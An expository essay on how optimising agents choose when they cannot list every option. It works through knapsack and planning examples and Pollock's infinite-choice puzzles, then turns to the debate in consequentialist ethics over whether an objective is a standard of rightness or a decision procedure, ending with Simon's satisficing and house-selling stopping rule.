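# How an optimising agent can choose among more actions than it can list

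## Choosing among options that cannot be listed

An optimising agent is a person, organisation or machine that chooses so as to make some quantity as high as possible. Decision theory, economics and much of computer science describe such an agent as attaching a value to each of its options and taking the one with the highest value. This description fits a choice between the bus and a taxi, but it fits badly when the agent must pick an investment portfolio, a delivery route or a plan for the coming year, because there are too many options to go through one at a time. Philosophers and computer scientists have asked what an agent can do in that position, and in what sense it still optimises.

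An option is anything the agent could choose: a single action, a plan (a sequence of actions) or a policy (a rule that fixes an action for every situation the agent might meet). The objective is the function that assigns each option, or its outcome, a value, where higher is better. When outcomes are uncertain the usual objective is expected utility. Utility is a number for how desirable an outcome is, and the expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

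EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is the option, o runs over the outcomes, and P(o | a) is the probability of o if the agent chooses a. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the orthodox theory of rational choice is essentially that an agent should prefer the option for which this sum is greatest.

The textbook Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents, in *One-Off Decisions*, gives a simple example of the calculation. A delivery robot can wear protective pads or leave them off, and can take a short way, where it risks falling down the stairs, or a long one. If it wears pads and takes the short way, an accident has a utility of 35 and a safe arrival has a utility of 95. If the chance of an accident is 0.2 (a figure chosen here for illustration), the expected utility is 0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 95 = 83. The robot calculates the expected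 utility of its other three options in the same way and chooses the option with the highest. Mathematicians write this choice as argmax EU(a), where argmax means the option that gives the highest expected utility, rather than the utility itself.

Going through every option in this way is exhaustive maximisation. It needs an evaluator, which assigns a number to each option. That number can differ from the option's true value under the objective. For example, a robot that has walked the short way only a few times may put the chance of an accident at 0.05 when it is really 0.2, which makes its estimate of that option's value wrong. The objective cannot be wrong in this sense, because it defines what a good choice is.

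### How fast option sets grow

The robot makes two decisions with two possible answers each, so it has four options. The textbook treats several simultaneous decisions as one composite decision, in which each option combines one answer from every decision. Each additional yes-or-no decision doubles the number of options, so n such decisions give 2ⁿ options.

At a million evaluations a second, 20 components take about a second, 40 take about 13 days, and 60 take about 36,500 years. A machine a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more components in the same time.

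The number of plans grows in the same way. With k actions available at each of T steps there are kᵀ sequences, so ten actions over twenty steps give 10²⁰ plans, which would keep the same machine busy for about three million years. An agent that distinguishes m situations and has k actions in each has kᵐ policies, and m doubles with each two-valued property the agent takes into account. The philosopher John Pollock, in *Against Optimality*, considered an agent that takes account of only 300 such properties of its surroundings. It can distinguish 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰, while the estimate he cites for the number of elementary particles in the universe is 10⁷⁸. A complete policy has to prescribe an action for each situation. Pollock granted that one general instruction might cover a large class of situations, but he thought it preposterous that this would solve the problem for an agent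 acting in the real world.

Some problems have a continuous range of actions, which cannot be listed even in principle. The joints of a robotic hand, for example, can take any angle, as Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021) observe in *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*.

An agent that cannot list its options can face three difficulties, and a faster computer helps with only some of them. The set may have no best option, the agent may be unable to find the best option in time, or it may already have found the best option but have no way to tell.

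### Option sets without a best member

Pollock posed the standard example in 1983, and Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints it. A bottle of EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever, so whatever day its owner picks to drink it, the next day would have been better. But never drinking it wastes the bottle. The owner can always tell which of two dates is better, but even unlimited computing power could not find the best date, because there isn't one.

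If an agent has finitely many options, at least one has a value that no other exceeds, as Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) point out in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*. An infinite set may have no such option, though many do. For example, if the value of a robot's grip varies continuously with the angle of one joint, and the joint can take any angle from 0 to 90 degrees inclusive, then some angle is best.

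How much the lack of a maximum matters depends on the shape of the objective. Arntzenius and his co-authors imagine that God offers a person any finite lifespan they name. If a longer life is always better but its utility approaches a ceiling, no answer is best, but a large enough number comes as close to the ceiling as anyone could want, so "pick a large number" is sensible advice. If utility instead rises in proportion to length, there is no ceiling to approach, and the advice has no content until someone sets a threshold. In that case, they conclude, "What should I do?" has no single answer. Decision theory can only rank two years above one, three above two, and so on. Vallentyne (2001), in *Infinity in ethics*, similarly concludes that where no option is maximally valuable, an agent can be morally required only to come near the maximum or to do enough.

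A procedure that works by repeated improvement can lead to a bad outcome. In a puzzle that Arntzenius and colleagues call Satan's Apple, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many she must leave the Garden, which she wants above all to avoid. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off taking any given piece than leaving it. If she applies this reasoning to every piece, she takes them all and is expelled.

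If Eve makes the whole selection at once, she should compare whole selections and ignore the piece-by-piece argument. The case is harder if she decides on one piece after another. Suppose she cannot bind herself to a plan and is certain that her present choice has no influence on her later ones. The authors hold that each bite is then rational, and that she is rationally required to eat her way out of the Garden. They admit that this conclusion can seem unwelcome, but they stand by it. In their view, Eve lacks a way to commit herself but is not irrational.

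The owner of the wine is in much the same position, since waiting one more day is always better. Aiming only for a good enough result does not fully remove the problem. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if taking a certain amount of value now would be satisfactory, then so is waiting to get more, and this holds at every moment. The proposed solution is to choose a rule for the whole future in advance and then follow it, which again requires some ability to commit.

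These cases all need eternity or an infinitely divisible apple, but Pollock argued that ordinary planning has the same structure. Suppose an office robot has to deliver a document to either of two offices, and going to office 1 is slightly easier. Going to office 1 is then better than going to office 2. But going to office 2 and then recharging the battery is better than only going to office 1, and going to office 1 and then recharging is better still. An agent can nearly always make the worse of two plans the better one by adding steps toward an unrelated goal. If a rational agent may adopt a plan only when no competing plan is better, it might never adopt any.

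The argument depends on leaving the range of goals open. If the goals, the actions and a deadline are fixed, there are finitely many plans, and one of them is at least as good as all the others. Pollock accepted this for what he called toy problems. He also considered comparing only plans that cover the rest of the agent's existence, which is the most thorough way to close the set because nobody can extend such plans. This brings back the 10⁹⁰ situations. An agent can often ensure that a best option exists by making its options complete, but there are then too many to search.

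### A best option that takes too long to find

Suppose that a best option exists. The rest of the discussion uses a small example in which an agent has a budget of 10 and can fund any of four projects, each at most once and only in full. The agent aims to maximise the total value of the projects it funds.

| Project | Cost | Value | Value per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 | 2.00 |
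| B | 4 | 7 | 1.75 |
| C | 6 | 11 | 1.83 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 1.33 |

Each option is a set of projects, and there are 2⁴ = 16 sets, some of which cost too much. Checking all 16 shows that the best affordable set is B and C, which costs exactly 10 and is worth 18.

Instead of checking all sixteen sets, an agent might rank the projects by value per unit of cost and fund them in that order, skipping any that no longer fit. It takes A first and has 5 left. C comes next but costs 6. B fits and leaves 1, which is too little for D. The agent ends with A and B, worth 17. The rule is quick, and its result is only about 6 per cent below the best. It falls short because A, which has the highest value per unit of cost, leaves an amount that the other projects don't fit well. B and C each offer slightly less value per unit of cost, but together they use the whole budget.

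Computer scientists call this the knapsack problem. Listing every possible set is easy with four projects, but with sixty it would again take 36,500 years. The theory of NP-hardness gives a reason to doubt that any method, even one that avoids listing every set, can always find the best one in a time that stays manageable as the number of projects grows.

The theory counts a method as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description, such as the square or the cube. A running time that doubles with every added component grows much faster than that. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every yes answer has evidence that anyone can check fast. "Is there an affordable set worth at least 18?" is such a question. Given B and C as evidence, anyone can confirm the yes with two additions. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for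 solving it would give a fast method for every question in NP. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, and so are many problems of scheduling, routing and packing. Nobody has found a fast method for any of them, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, although nobody has proved it.

NP-hardness concerns the difficulty of finding one method that solves every instance of a problem correctly and quickly, so a particular instance may still be easy. For example, if the budget covers every project, the agent funds them all. If all the projects cost the same, it sorts them by value and funds them in order until the budget runs out.

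When costs are whole numbers and the budget is moderate, the agent can find the best set of projects without listing every set. It keeps a table with one entry for each possible amount of money, recording the best value that amount can buy from the projects considered so far. For each new project, it updates every entry by comparing the old value with the new project's value plus the best value the remaining money could buy without it, and keeping the larger. With 60 projects and a budget of 1,000, this takes about 60,000 comparisons, while there are more than 10¹⁸ possible sets. The table becomes unmanageable only when the budget has many digits, because each further digit makes the table ten times as long.

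Pollock gives a more striking example of an enormous problem that is easy. There are 300 numbered blocks on a table and a button for each. Pushing a button costs two dollars and sends a robot arm to remove the matching block. The agent earns 100 dollars if the arm succeeds. Half the blocks, on average, are greasy. The arm always lifts a clean block but lifts a greasy one only one time in ten. The agent has 300 chances to push a button and may pay a dollar between pushes to look at the table. The blocks can be in 2⁶⁰⁰ different states, and the agent can be in more than 10⁷⁴⁴ different states of knowledge about them. Pollock reported that none of the planning programs he had surveyed could solve the problem, and that everyone he tried it on quickly answered that the agent should push each button once and not bother to look.

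A first push on any block succeeds with probability 0.55 and earns 53 dollars on average after its cost. A second push can succeed only if the block is greasy, and it earns at most 8 dollars. With 300 pushes and 300 blocks, the agent should therefore push each block once. The number of states shows how much computation exhaustive maximisation would take, but it can be a poor guide to how hard the problem is for an agent that notices its structure.

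### A best option that the agent cannot recognise

Suppose the agent is considering the set B and C. It can easily check that the set costs 10 and is worth 18. To know that the set is the best, it must also rule out the other fifteen, which it can't do by looking at B and C alone. With sixty projects, it would have to rule out more than a billion billion alternatives. An agent could find the best set by luck in the first second and have no reason to stop looking, because it couldn't tell that the set was the best.

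Pollock argued that planning should not aim for optimality, even where an optimal plan exists, because an agent reasoning about an open-ended world never finishes considering everything. It therefore cannot know that it has found the best plan, and it has to act in the meantime. In his view, the agent should act on the best plan it has found so far and replace it when it finds a better one.

His reasoning is persuasive for the planetary rovers he had in mind, but it does not carry over to every large problem, as his own blocks show. No push can earn more than 53 dollars on average, so 300 pushes cannot earn more than 15,900, and pushing each button once earns exactly that. This proves that no other plan does better, without examining any of them. An agent therefore needs such an argument to recognise a best option, and it may lack one even when it has found the right answer.

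A faulty evaluator can also make the agent miss the best option, even when the agent has listed it. If the agent overrates project A at 12, then A and B together appear to be worth 19. The agent could list all sixteen sets, including the best one, B and C, and still choose wrongly.

### The parts of a workable procedure

An agent that cannot list all its options has to choose from a few of them. Any workable procedure for doing this has a candidate generator, which produces the options to consider, an evaluator, which judges them, and a stopping rule, which determines when the agent stops and acts.

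In the rule that ranks projects by value per unit of cost, the ranking is the candidate generator, the evaluator adds up costs and values, and the procedure stops at the end of the list. The rule failed because the ranking never generated the set of B and C. The evaluation was correct, and evaluating the generated sets more carefully would not have raised the total from 17 to 18.

Hubert and colleagues built the same division into Sampled MuZero, which extends MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to plan in games with few enough moves to list. Sampled MuZero draws a small number of actions from a probability distribution, the candidate generator, and plans over only those. In Go, it still played at a high level while considering only a small fraction of the possible moves.

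Pollock proposed a loop for agents whose planning never ends. The agent keeps a master plan M, which merges all the plans it has adopted and not yet carried out, and which starts out empty. It thinks of a change C, which may add some plans and delete others, and estimates the difference that the change would make:

MEV(C, M) = EV(M Δ C) − EV(M)

Here EV is expected value and M Δ C is the master plan after the change. If the difference is positive, the agent adopts the change and looks for another. It finds candidates mostly by working backwards from its goals, since plans put together at random would seldom be worth anything.

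The loop has no stopping rule. Pollock left that to circumstances, since the agent eventually has to act and then acts on the plan it has. This is reasonable for a rover with a sandstorm approaching. In Pollock's own example of the bottle of wine, however, postponing the opening by a day always has a positive marginal value, so the agent postpones it every time it considers doing so. The bottle stays shut until something outside the loop, either a deadline or a threshold fixed beforehand, makes the agent open it.

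## The objective as a standard of correctness and as a decision procedure

When the agent with a budget of 10 ranked its projects by value per unit of cost, it funded A and B, worth 17, and missed B and C, worth 18. Whether it made a mistake depends on which of two roles the objective plays. As a standard of correctness, the objective makes an option right if no other available option has a higher value, so the agent chose wrongly. As a decision procedure, the objective is what the agent uses to choose, most directly by exhaustive maximisation. The agent used a quicker procedure instead and applied it correctly.

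A standard can apply to an option even if nobody can tell whether the option meets it, but a procedure has to be a series of steps that someone can take. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, points out that "maximise expected utility" states a condition that an act must meet without saying how to find such an act, so it is not a procedure.

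Philosophers drew the distinction mostly in arguments about act utilitarianism, a moral theory that poses an enormous maximisation problem. According to Eggleston's *Act utilitarianism* (2014), the theory counts an act as right when no other act open to the agent would have led to more well-being overall. The total includes the well-being of every creature, at any place and time. Plato wrote his dialogues over two thousand years ago and they still please or annoy students, so the exact moral value of writing them remains unsettled.

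### How utilitarians separated the two roles

The philosopher F. H. Bradley complained in 1876 that utilitarianism would have people constantly reasoning about cases, and that this would be the death of morality. Utilitarians denied asking for this. *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited* (Pettit 2024) quotes two of them. Henry Sidgwick wrote that people need not always consciously aim at the end that supplies the criterion of rightness. The jurist John Austin had said earlier in the century that no sound utilitarian ever thought a lover should kiss his mistress "with an eye to a common weal".

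Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, gave this reply its modern form. He argued that objections based on the difficulty of applying the theory fail because they do not sharply separate an account of what makes acts right from a procedure for making decisions. J. J. C. Smart, whom Feldman quotes, called an act "right" if it in fact produces the best results and "rational" if it is the act likely to do so on the agent's evidence.

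In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare divided moral thought into two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow ordinary rules and emotional dispositions, which they have reason to accept because accepting them does good. At the critical level, they work out what is actually right. Hare imagined an archangel with superhuman powers of thought who would need only the critical level, but human beings need the intuitive level for most decisions. Daniel Jacobson writes, in a summary reprinted in Peped's *Extract 3* (2010), that a theory of this kind can hold that good people will often be disposed neither to do the right act nor even to aim at it.

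Peter Railton applied the distinction in 1984 to consequentialism, the wider family of theories that judge by consequences but need not count only well-being. Bergström (1996), in *Reflections on Consequentialism*, quotes his definitions. A subjective consequentialist holds that whenever people face a choice, they should try to determine which act would do the most good and then try to do it. An objective consequentialist holds only that an act is right if it would in fact do the most good. How people should decide is then an empirical question, and Railton did not think it was easy.

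Ord (2005) observed in *Consequentialism and decision procedures* that textbooks usually mention this reply only briefly, although it may imply that a consequentialist should give up calculation altogether. In his later doctoral thesis, *Beyond action*, Ord judged motives and ways of deciding directly by their consequences, because he thought that neither a theory about acts nor a theory about rules could assess them adequately.

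If an agent also uses its objective to choose a decision procedure, the best procedure may not be the one that finds the best option most often. In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, Hooker (2020) compares a procedure that produces 990 acts that maximise the good and 10 disasters with one that produces 1,000 acts that all fall slightly short of the maximum. Suppose a maximising act is worth 10, a disaster −1,000 and a slightly worse act 9. The first procedure then yields 9,900 − 10,000 = −100, and the second yields 9,000. An agent that cares about total value should prefer the second, even though none of its acts is right by the maximising standard.

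### The objection from impracticality

The objection that Bales wanted to answer can be set out as an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. A correct theory of what to choose must be one that agents can use when they choose.
2. Agents cannot use the principle "take the best of all available acts".
3. Therefore that principle is not a correct theory of what to choose.

Premise 2 is hard to deny for decisions of any size. Hooker writes that a person would have to know all the available acts, their possible consequences, and the value and probability of each consequence. Some of this information is unavailable, and gathering the rest may not be worth the effort. In his example, someone who walks to work is deciding between two cheap bicycles that differ little in value. Each day without a bicycle adds forty-five minutes of travel. Sixty working days of research would add 45 hours,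 which is probably more time than getting the better bicycle is worth.

John Stuart Mill thought people could rely on what humanity had learned about the tendencies of actions. As Eggleston says, knowing these tendencies is not enough if a theory judges an act by all its actual effects, however unusual or distant. Hitler's ancestors, for example, could not have known that having children would contribute to the Holocaust.

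Bales uses his distinction to reject premise 1 and leaves premise 2 unchallenged. Only a decision procedure has to be usable, and the principle was not meant as one. The project example partly supports him, because B and C is the best affordable set whether or not the agent has time to discover it. With sixty projects, some set is still the best even if nobody ever identifies it. Being unable to use this fact in choosing would give an agent no reason to deny it.

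Defenders of other moral theories need the same reply. In a later paper, *True and Useful*, Feldman calls the difficulty the implementability problem. *Assessing Decision Procedures* (2012) reports his suggestion that it arises for any moral theory on which facts unknown to the agent can matter. A duty not to injure anyone, for example, gives no guidance to a person who cannot tell which of two switches would injure someone. If premise 1 were true, it would rule out many other moral theories as well as utilitarianism.

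### Why expected utility does not shorten the list

Some utilitarians have attacked premise 2 instead. They say agents often can't know which act will turn out best but can work out which has the highest expected utility. Some make expected utility the new standard of rightness, while others keep actual results as the standard and use expected utility in the decision procedure.

Feldman takes his example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Dr. Jill has a patient with a nasty disease. Drug B will certainly cure him with some side effects, an outcome worth 75. Of drugs A and C, one would cure him completely, worth 100, and the other would kill him, worth −100, but she can't tell which is which. Doing nothing is worth −50. If the chances are even, A and C each have an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, so B has the highest expected utility. Yet Dr. Jill knows that either A or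 C would have better actual results than B. A doctor who judges acts by their actual results should here follow a decision procedure that she knows will select a wrong act.

Expected utility looks practical in this case because somebody has already reduced Dr. Jill's options to four. Feldman's full procedure has nine steps. Dr. Jill must list her alternatives, list every possible outcome of the first, write down each outcome's value and probability, multiply the two, add up the products, repeat this for every other alternative, and then identify and perform an act with the highest total.

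She can't complete even the first step. Feldman found at least 24,000 prescription drugs available in the United States, which she could prescribe in different doses and combinations. He estimates that she has well over a million alternatives, and there are about 288 million possible pairs of drugs alone. Each alternative has at least thousands of possible outcomes, since an outcome here is a whole way the world might go. She doesn't know most of their values or probabilities. Even if she did, Feldman remarks, her patient would die before she finished the arithmetic for one alternative.

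Smart had conceded that people can often make only rough estimates and may sometimes have to toss a penny. Feldman replies that this gives up the supposed advantage of expected utility over actual utility, because if guessing is acceptable, someone who wants to maximise actual utility may guess too. He admits that explicit calculation can make sense when a doctor has a few treatments to compare, published success rates and plenty of time, but he thinks such cases are rare.

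The philosopher Elizabeth Harman suggested that people might know which option has the highest expected utility without calculating it. Feldman doubts that human intuition is that good. His doubt is reasonable in Dr. Jill's case but too sweeping as a general rule, because Pollock's agent, faced with 300 blocks that are each greasy or clean, could prove that pushing every button once was best without listing its plans. But an agent can only do this if the problem has the right structure, and defining the objective as expected utility does not provide that structure.

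Expected utility helps an agent that does not know what will happen, but it does not reduce the number of options. The four projects show this more clearly than the medical case because their costs and values are certain. Expected utility and actual utility are therefore the same, and an agent that replaces one with the other still has sixteen sets of projects to compare.

Feldman's argument therefore undermines only one answer to the objection from impracticality. He was not convinced that the objection had any merit, and he thought Bales had answered it satisfactorily long before.

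### Wrong by a good procedure, right by luck

Suppose the agent with four projects has time for one pass down its list, and no other procedure it could run in that time does better on problems of this kind. It funds A and B. That is the wrong set, because B and C together are worth more. But the agent made no mistake in how it decided, and it should use the same procedure next time.

Hooker gives a moral version of the case. Your boss asks whether you left work early yesterday. You did, and you tell her so because you follow a rule against lying, which is part of the best decision procedure you could have. Your answer annoys her and creates tension between you. If a lie would have had better results, telling the truth was wrong by the act-consequentialist standard. The standard and the procedure can still conflict when acts are judged by their expected results. If you are nearly sure that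 she would never find out, lying may also have the higher expected value. Hooker adds that such conflicts are rarer under the expected-value standard, since being caught in a lie usually does so much harm that even a small chance of it counts heavily.

The reverse can also happen. A doctor in one of Feldman's examples looks up two treatments and tries to calculate their expected utilities, but he has been drinking and keeps making mistakes. Frustrated, he hands over the first bottle of pills from his drawer of free samples, and it happens to be the treatment with the highest expected utility. If expected utility is the standard, he chose the right act, but nobody would recommend how he chose it.

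A second doctor does every calculation twice, but a burst of solar radiation disturbs his calculator and he prescribes a treatment that does not maximise expected utility. Feldman holds that this doctor is blameless and the first is not. He uses the two cases to argue against the proposal that a person is blameless exactly when the chosen act has the highest expected utility. His verdicts seem right, and they suggest that blame depends at least as much on how a person decides as on what they choose.

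An outside observer who sees a single result, good or bad, therefore has weak evidence of how good the agent's procedure is.

### When calculating defeats its own end

In the cases so far, calculating every option was impossible or took too much effort. Sometimes it would be harmful even if it were effortless. Railton described a husband called John, whose friends admire the care he takes of his wife, Anne. When one remarks on it, John explains that people should help each other where they are specially well placed to do so, and that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone else does. Anne might well be hurt by this. She would probably want him to look after her because he loves her, and his answer makes it sound as if he does so because that is where his effort does the most good.

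If John weighed up every kindness in this way, he might identify the most useful act each time and still have a worse marriage. The marriage is part of the good he is trying to produce, so by his own standard he should stop calculating. This does not make the standard self-defeating in Derek Parfit's sense. *Is Objective Consequentialism Self-Defeating?* (Sachs 2004) quotes Parfit's definition: a moral theory is self-defeating if, according to it, people ought to do what will cause their moral aims to be worse achieved. Sachs points out that a theory does not meet this definition just because attempts to follow it might turn out badly. John's standard requires him to stop calculating, so the harm comes from his using it as a decision procedure.

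Critics also call act utilitarianism self-defeating because calculating would harm whole societies. Eggleston reports their expectation that if everyone decided by calculating overall well-being, decisions would become painfully slow and people would resolve uncertain predictions in their own favour. Nobody could rely on a plan, since everyone would reconsider it at each step, and honesty and friendship would suffer. Hooker adds that if people knew that others would steal or break promises whenever a biased calculation favoured it, they would have to spend much of their time protecting themselves. These harms come partly from being known to calculate, so even someone who calculated perfectly could cause some of them.

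Utilitarians who accept Bales's distinction can grant all of this, because the charge assumes that people use the theory as a decision procedure. They recommend whichever procedure would do the most good if a given person had it. Eggleston thinks that for most people this is probably some form of common-sense morality. He also warns against treating honesty and friendship merely as signs of high total utility, as a shopper might use colour and firmness to find the most delicious tomato. People with the best procedure value these things for their own sake and feel guilty at the thought of setting them aside.

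Railton's alternative to John is Juan, who acts out of love for his wife without first checking that this does the most good. But he would change his way of life if he came to think it morally indefensible. His love will sometimes lead him to spend money on visiting her when donating it would do more good. Railton accepted that such an act is wrong by the objective standard, and that Juan may still have the character he ought to have.

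Pettit reduces the conflict in another way, by holding the agent responsible for how he decides as well as what he does, and by counting the effects an act has because of the attitude behind it. If John helps Anne out of love, he gives her love as well as help, whereas calculated help would not give her love. On this view, some acts that seem optimal but that a loving husband would not choose are less good than they seem. But other people will sometimes still lose more from his love than Anne gains, and then deciding out of love will lead him to acts that are wrong by the standard.

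### Whether a standard that cannot guide is idle

Bergström thinks that the distinction protects the standard but makes it pointless. He imagines planning an afternoon at the cinema when he could instead spend the money on a lottery ticket, win a million dollars and give it to Oxfam. Ten thousand tickets are still for sale, and buyers may ask for any number. The winning number is 4711. He can ask for it, and doing so would have the best results, so according to objective consequentialism he ought to. Bergström finds this unacceptable, because a moral norm is supposed to guide action and nobody could follow this one.

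He also argues that "ought" implies "can" and "can" implies "knows how", so because people don't know how to maximise value, it is false that they ought to. The weak step is from "can" to "knows how". A person can dial the combination that opens a safe without knowing that it is the combination, just as Bergström can ask for ticket 4711. There may be another sense of "can" in which he cannot pick out the winning ticket, and if "ought" requires ability in that sense, he is right. The dispute is then largely about the word "ought" and does not affect the claim that 4711 was the best ticket to buy.

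A standard may also guide an agent before or after a choice, even when it can't do so at the moment of choosing. Anyone who knows that B and C together are worth 18 can see that the ranking rule's choice was worth 1 less, and can ask whether another rule would have done better. Juan's concern for the overall good similarly gives him a reason to reconsider how he lives. This reply succeeds only if the agent can compare procedures well enough to learn something. If comparing procedures is as hard as comparing acts, Bergström's complaint applies to procedures too, and an agent that has to decide how to decide may face a regress.

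### Rules in the procedure but not in the standard

Hooker agrees with act-consequentialists that people should mostly decide by rules, but he rejects their view that the rules play no part in making an act right. To call an act wrong is to condemn it, and it seems odd to condemn someone for an act that resulted from following the procedure the theory prescribes.

Act-consequentialists usually reply that whether an act was right and whether to blame the agent are separate questions, and that people should blame an agent only when blaming does the most good. Hooker finds this worse, because someone could follow the prescribed procedure, arrive at the right act and still be a proper target of blame if blaming them happened to be useful. He admits that the position is consistent but considers it extremely counterintuitive.

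Hooker's own solution is rule-consequentialism, which holds that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by the code of rules whose widespread acceptance would have the best expected results. The rules are then part of both the standard and the procedure, so someone who follows them does not act wrongly. Critics object that a theory devoted to good results cannot consistently forbid an act that would have better results than the acts it allows. Hooker answers that he defends the theory as the best fit with people's considered moral convictions, and does not start from a commitment to maximise the good. The code also includes a rule to prevent disasters, which overrides the other rules.

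Act-consequentialists have a less drastic reply, which Hooker mentions. They can blame people only for wrong acts that lack an adequate excuse, and count faithful use of the right procedure as an excuse. On this view, the agent who told the boss the truth acted wrongly but is not to blame. This seems reasonable, and it matches how people treat the doctor with the faulty calculator.

An agent with a fixed objective also needs a standard that is separate from its ranking rule. If the rule became part of the standard for choosing projects, A and B would count as correct, and nobody could say that the rule had led the agent to a worse choice. Hooker's argument relies on convictions about promises, honesty and blame. Those convictions have no obvious counterpart when an agent only has to choose projects worth as much as possible, so the case for changing the standard mostly disappears.

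### Theories that people should not believe

If calculating is harmful, believing the standard is true may be harmful too, because people who believe it will be tempted to calculate. A utilitarian might then conclude that most people should accept ordinary morality and never hear about utilitarianism. Sidgwick accepted part of this, and Bergström quotes his remark that it may be best for a society to have conflicting moral codes at a certain stage of its development. Hooker thinks morality should instead consist of rules suitable for everyone to know and share, an idea he takes from John Rawls.

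One reply is that a claim can be true even if believing it does harm. Hooker makes this point in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, where he criticises an argument for his own theory. The theory whose acceptance would have the best results may not be the correct one. So if utilitarianism recommends secrecy, that does not show that it is false.

People who follow rules without knowing their purpose cannot tell when the rules have stopped serving it. Juan avoids this problem because he keeps his standard in the background and would respond if his way of life failed to meet it. When an engineer trains a policy on an objective that the policy never uses to choose actions, the engineer or someone else has to check whether the policy still serves that objective.

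### The same split in decision theory

Theorists also disagree about how to read P(o | a), the probability that weights each outcome in the formula for expected utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, evidential decision theorists read it as an ordinary conditional probability, which is how likely the outcome is given that the agent performs the act. Causal decision theorists want it to reflect only what the act would bring about.

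The standard test is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick made famous in 1969. An agent may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing 1,000 dollars. A predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty. Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. On the evidential reading, the expected value of taking one box is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars, and that of taking both is 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000 dollars. On the causal reading, the agent can no longer affect the contents, so taking both boxes earns 1,000 dollars more than taking one, whatever the closed box contains.

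Suppose an engineer is building a machine to face this choice, and the predictor will inspect the machine's program before filling the box. The engineer can still affect the contents, so even by the causal standard the engineer should build a machine that takes only one box. When the machine chooses, however, it should take both by the same standard. A causal decision theorist can consistently call the design rational and the resulting choice irrational, much as Railton approves of Juan's character but not of everything Juan does. Arntzenius and his co-authors made a similar claim about Eve, who in their view lacked a way to commit herself but was not irrational.

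Critics take the conflict as evidence against the causal standard, because they find it strange to call a choice irrational when a well-designed agent would make it and end up richer. Defenders answer that someone can reward almost any way of choosing. If a donor paid a million dollars to everyone whose machine funded projects in alphabetical order, engineers should build such machines, but this would not show that alphabetical order is a sensible way to choose projects. The critics can reply that Newcomb's predictor responds only to which boxes the machine will take, not to how it reasons, and any machine is free to take only one box.

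The defenders' answer resembles an objection that *Ord on Global Consequentialism (2009)* raises against applying consequentialism to decision procedures. People can disagree about whether good results are the only reasons for acting. But according to the post, it is far less clear what a consequentialist and an opponent would disagree about when they assess a procedure, just as it is when they assess a climate. Both can agree that having the procedure would be fortunate and still disagree about whether the choices it produces are rational.

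Engineers can often proceed without settling that disagreement, since they want to know which design will do best. They still need to know what situations the machine will face and when its choices can affect the outcome. The engineer in Newcomb's problem should build the one-box machine only because the predictor inspects the program after it is written. If the predictor had filled the box before the engineer began, without regard to the design, the causal standard would favour a machine that takes both boxes.

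## Standards that can be met without finding the best option

If an agent must take the best available option, the agent that funded A and B chose wrongly, even though its total of 17 is only 1 below the best possible. By the same standard, an agent that wastes its whole budget also chooses wrongly. Some theorists have therefore proposed lower standards, which an agent can meet without comparing every option.

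### Satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon made the best-known proposal in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He argued that the usual theory is too demanding because it requires people to value every possible outcome and rank them all consistently. He found no evidence that anyone does this in a complicated situation. He described a simpler procedure, which he later named satisficing. The agent divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, then examines its options one at a time and takes the first that is sure to lead to a satisfactory outcome. For example, a person selling a house might accept the first offer of at least $15,000.

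A chess player who needs only a good move, not the best one, can search far fewer sequences of moves. Simon tried this on two positions from the middle of a game. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. He looked for a clearly winning line, then checked the opponent's possible replies, and had to examine fewer than 100 sequences.

How much work satisficing saves depends on how common satisfactory options are. With a threshold of 17, one quick pass down the list of projects is enough. With a threshold of 18, only the best of the sixteen sets is satisfactory, so the agent has to find that one. An agent that could quickly find a satisfactory set for any threshold, or establish that there was none, could also maximise quickly by raising the threshold after each success and lowering it after each failure. The four projects are worth 32 in total, so six well-chosen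 thresholds would always be enough to find the best affordable value. Since maximising is NP-hard here, satisficing with an arbitrary threshold is too.

If the threshold is 19, no set is satisfactory. Simon described two responses. The agent can look for options it had not considered, or the threshold, which he called the aspiration level, can fall when satisfactory options are hard to find and rise when they are easy to find. A falling threshold ensures that the agent eventually finds something acceptable. But the threshold then depends partly on the agent's failure to find better options, so an agent with a poor candidate generator ends up with a low standard.

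Satisficing also lets an agent pursue several values without deciding how much of one is worth giving up for another. Someone choosing a job can set a minimum for salary, climate and anything else they care about, and accept any job that meets every minimum. Which acceptable job they take then depends on which one they find first.

### Whether the threshold is a standard or a stopping rule

Simon considered the objection that a house seller who finds both 16,000 and 25,000 dollars satisfactory would still rather have 25,000. He replied, in part, that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller must answer each before seeing the next. The seller then needs a rule for when to stop waiting. Simon worked out that the best rule is to set each day's acceptance price equal to the average price the seller can expect if the house does not sell that day.

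Suppose the seller has three days and gets one offer a day, equally likely to be 12,000, 15,000 or 18,000 dollars. On the last day the seller must take whatever comes, which is worth 15,000 on average, so on the second day the seller should accept 15,000 or more. If the second day's offer is 12,000, the seller turns it down and gets an average of 15,000 on the last day. The average price from the second day onwards is therefore (18,000 + 15,000 + 15,000) / 3 = 16,000, so on the first day the seller should hold out for at least 16,000.

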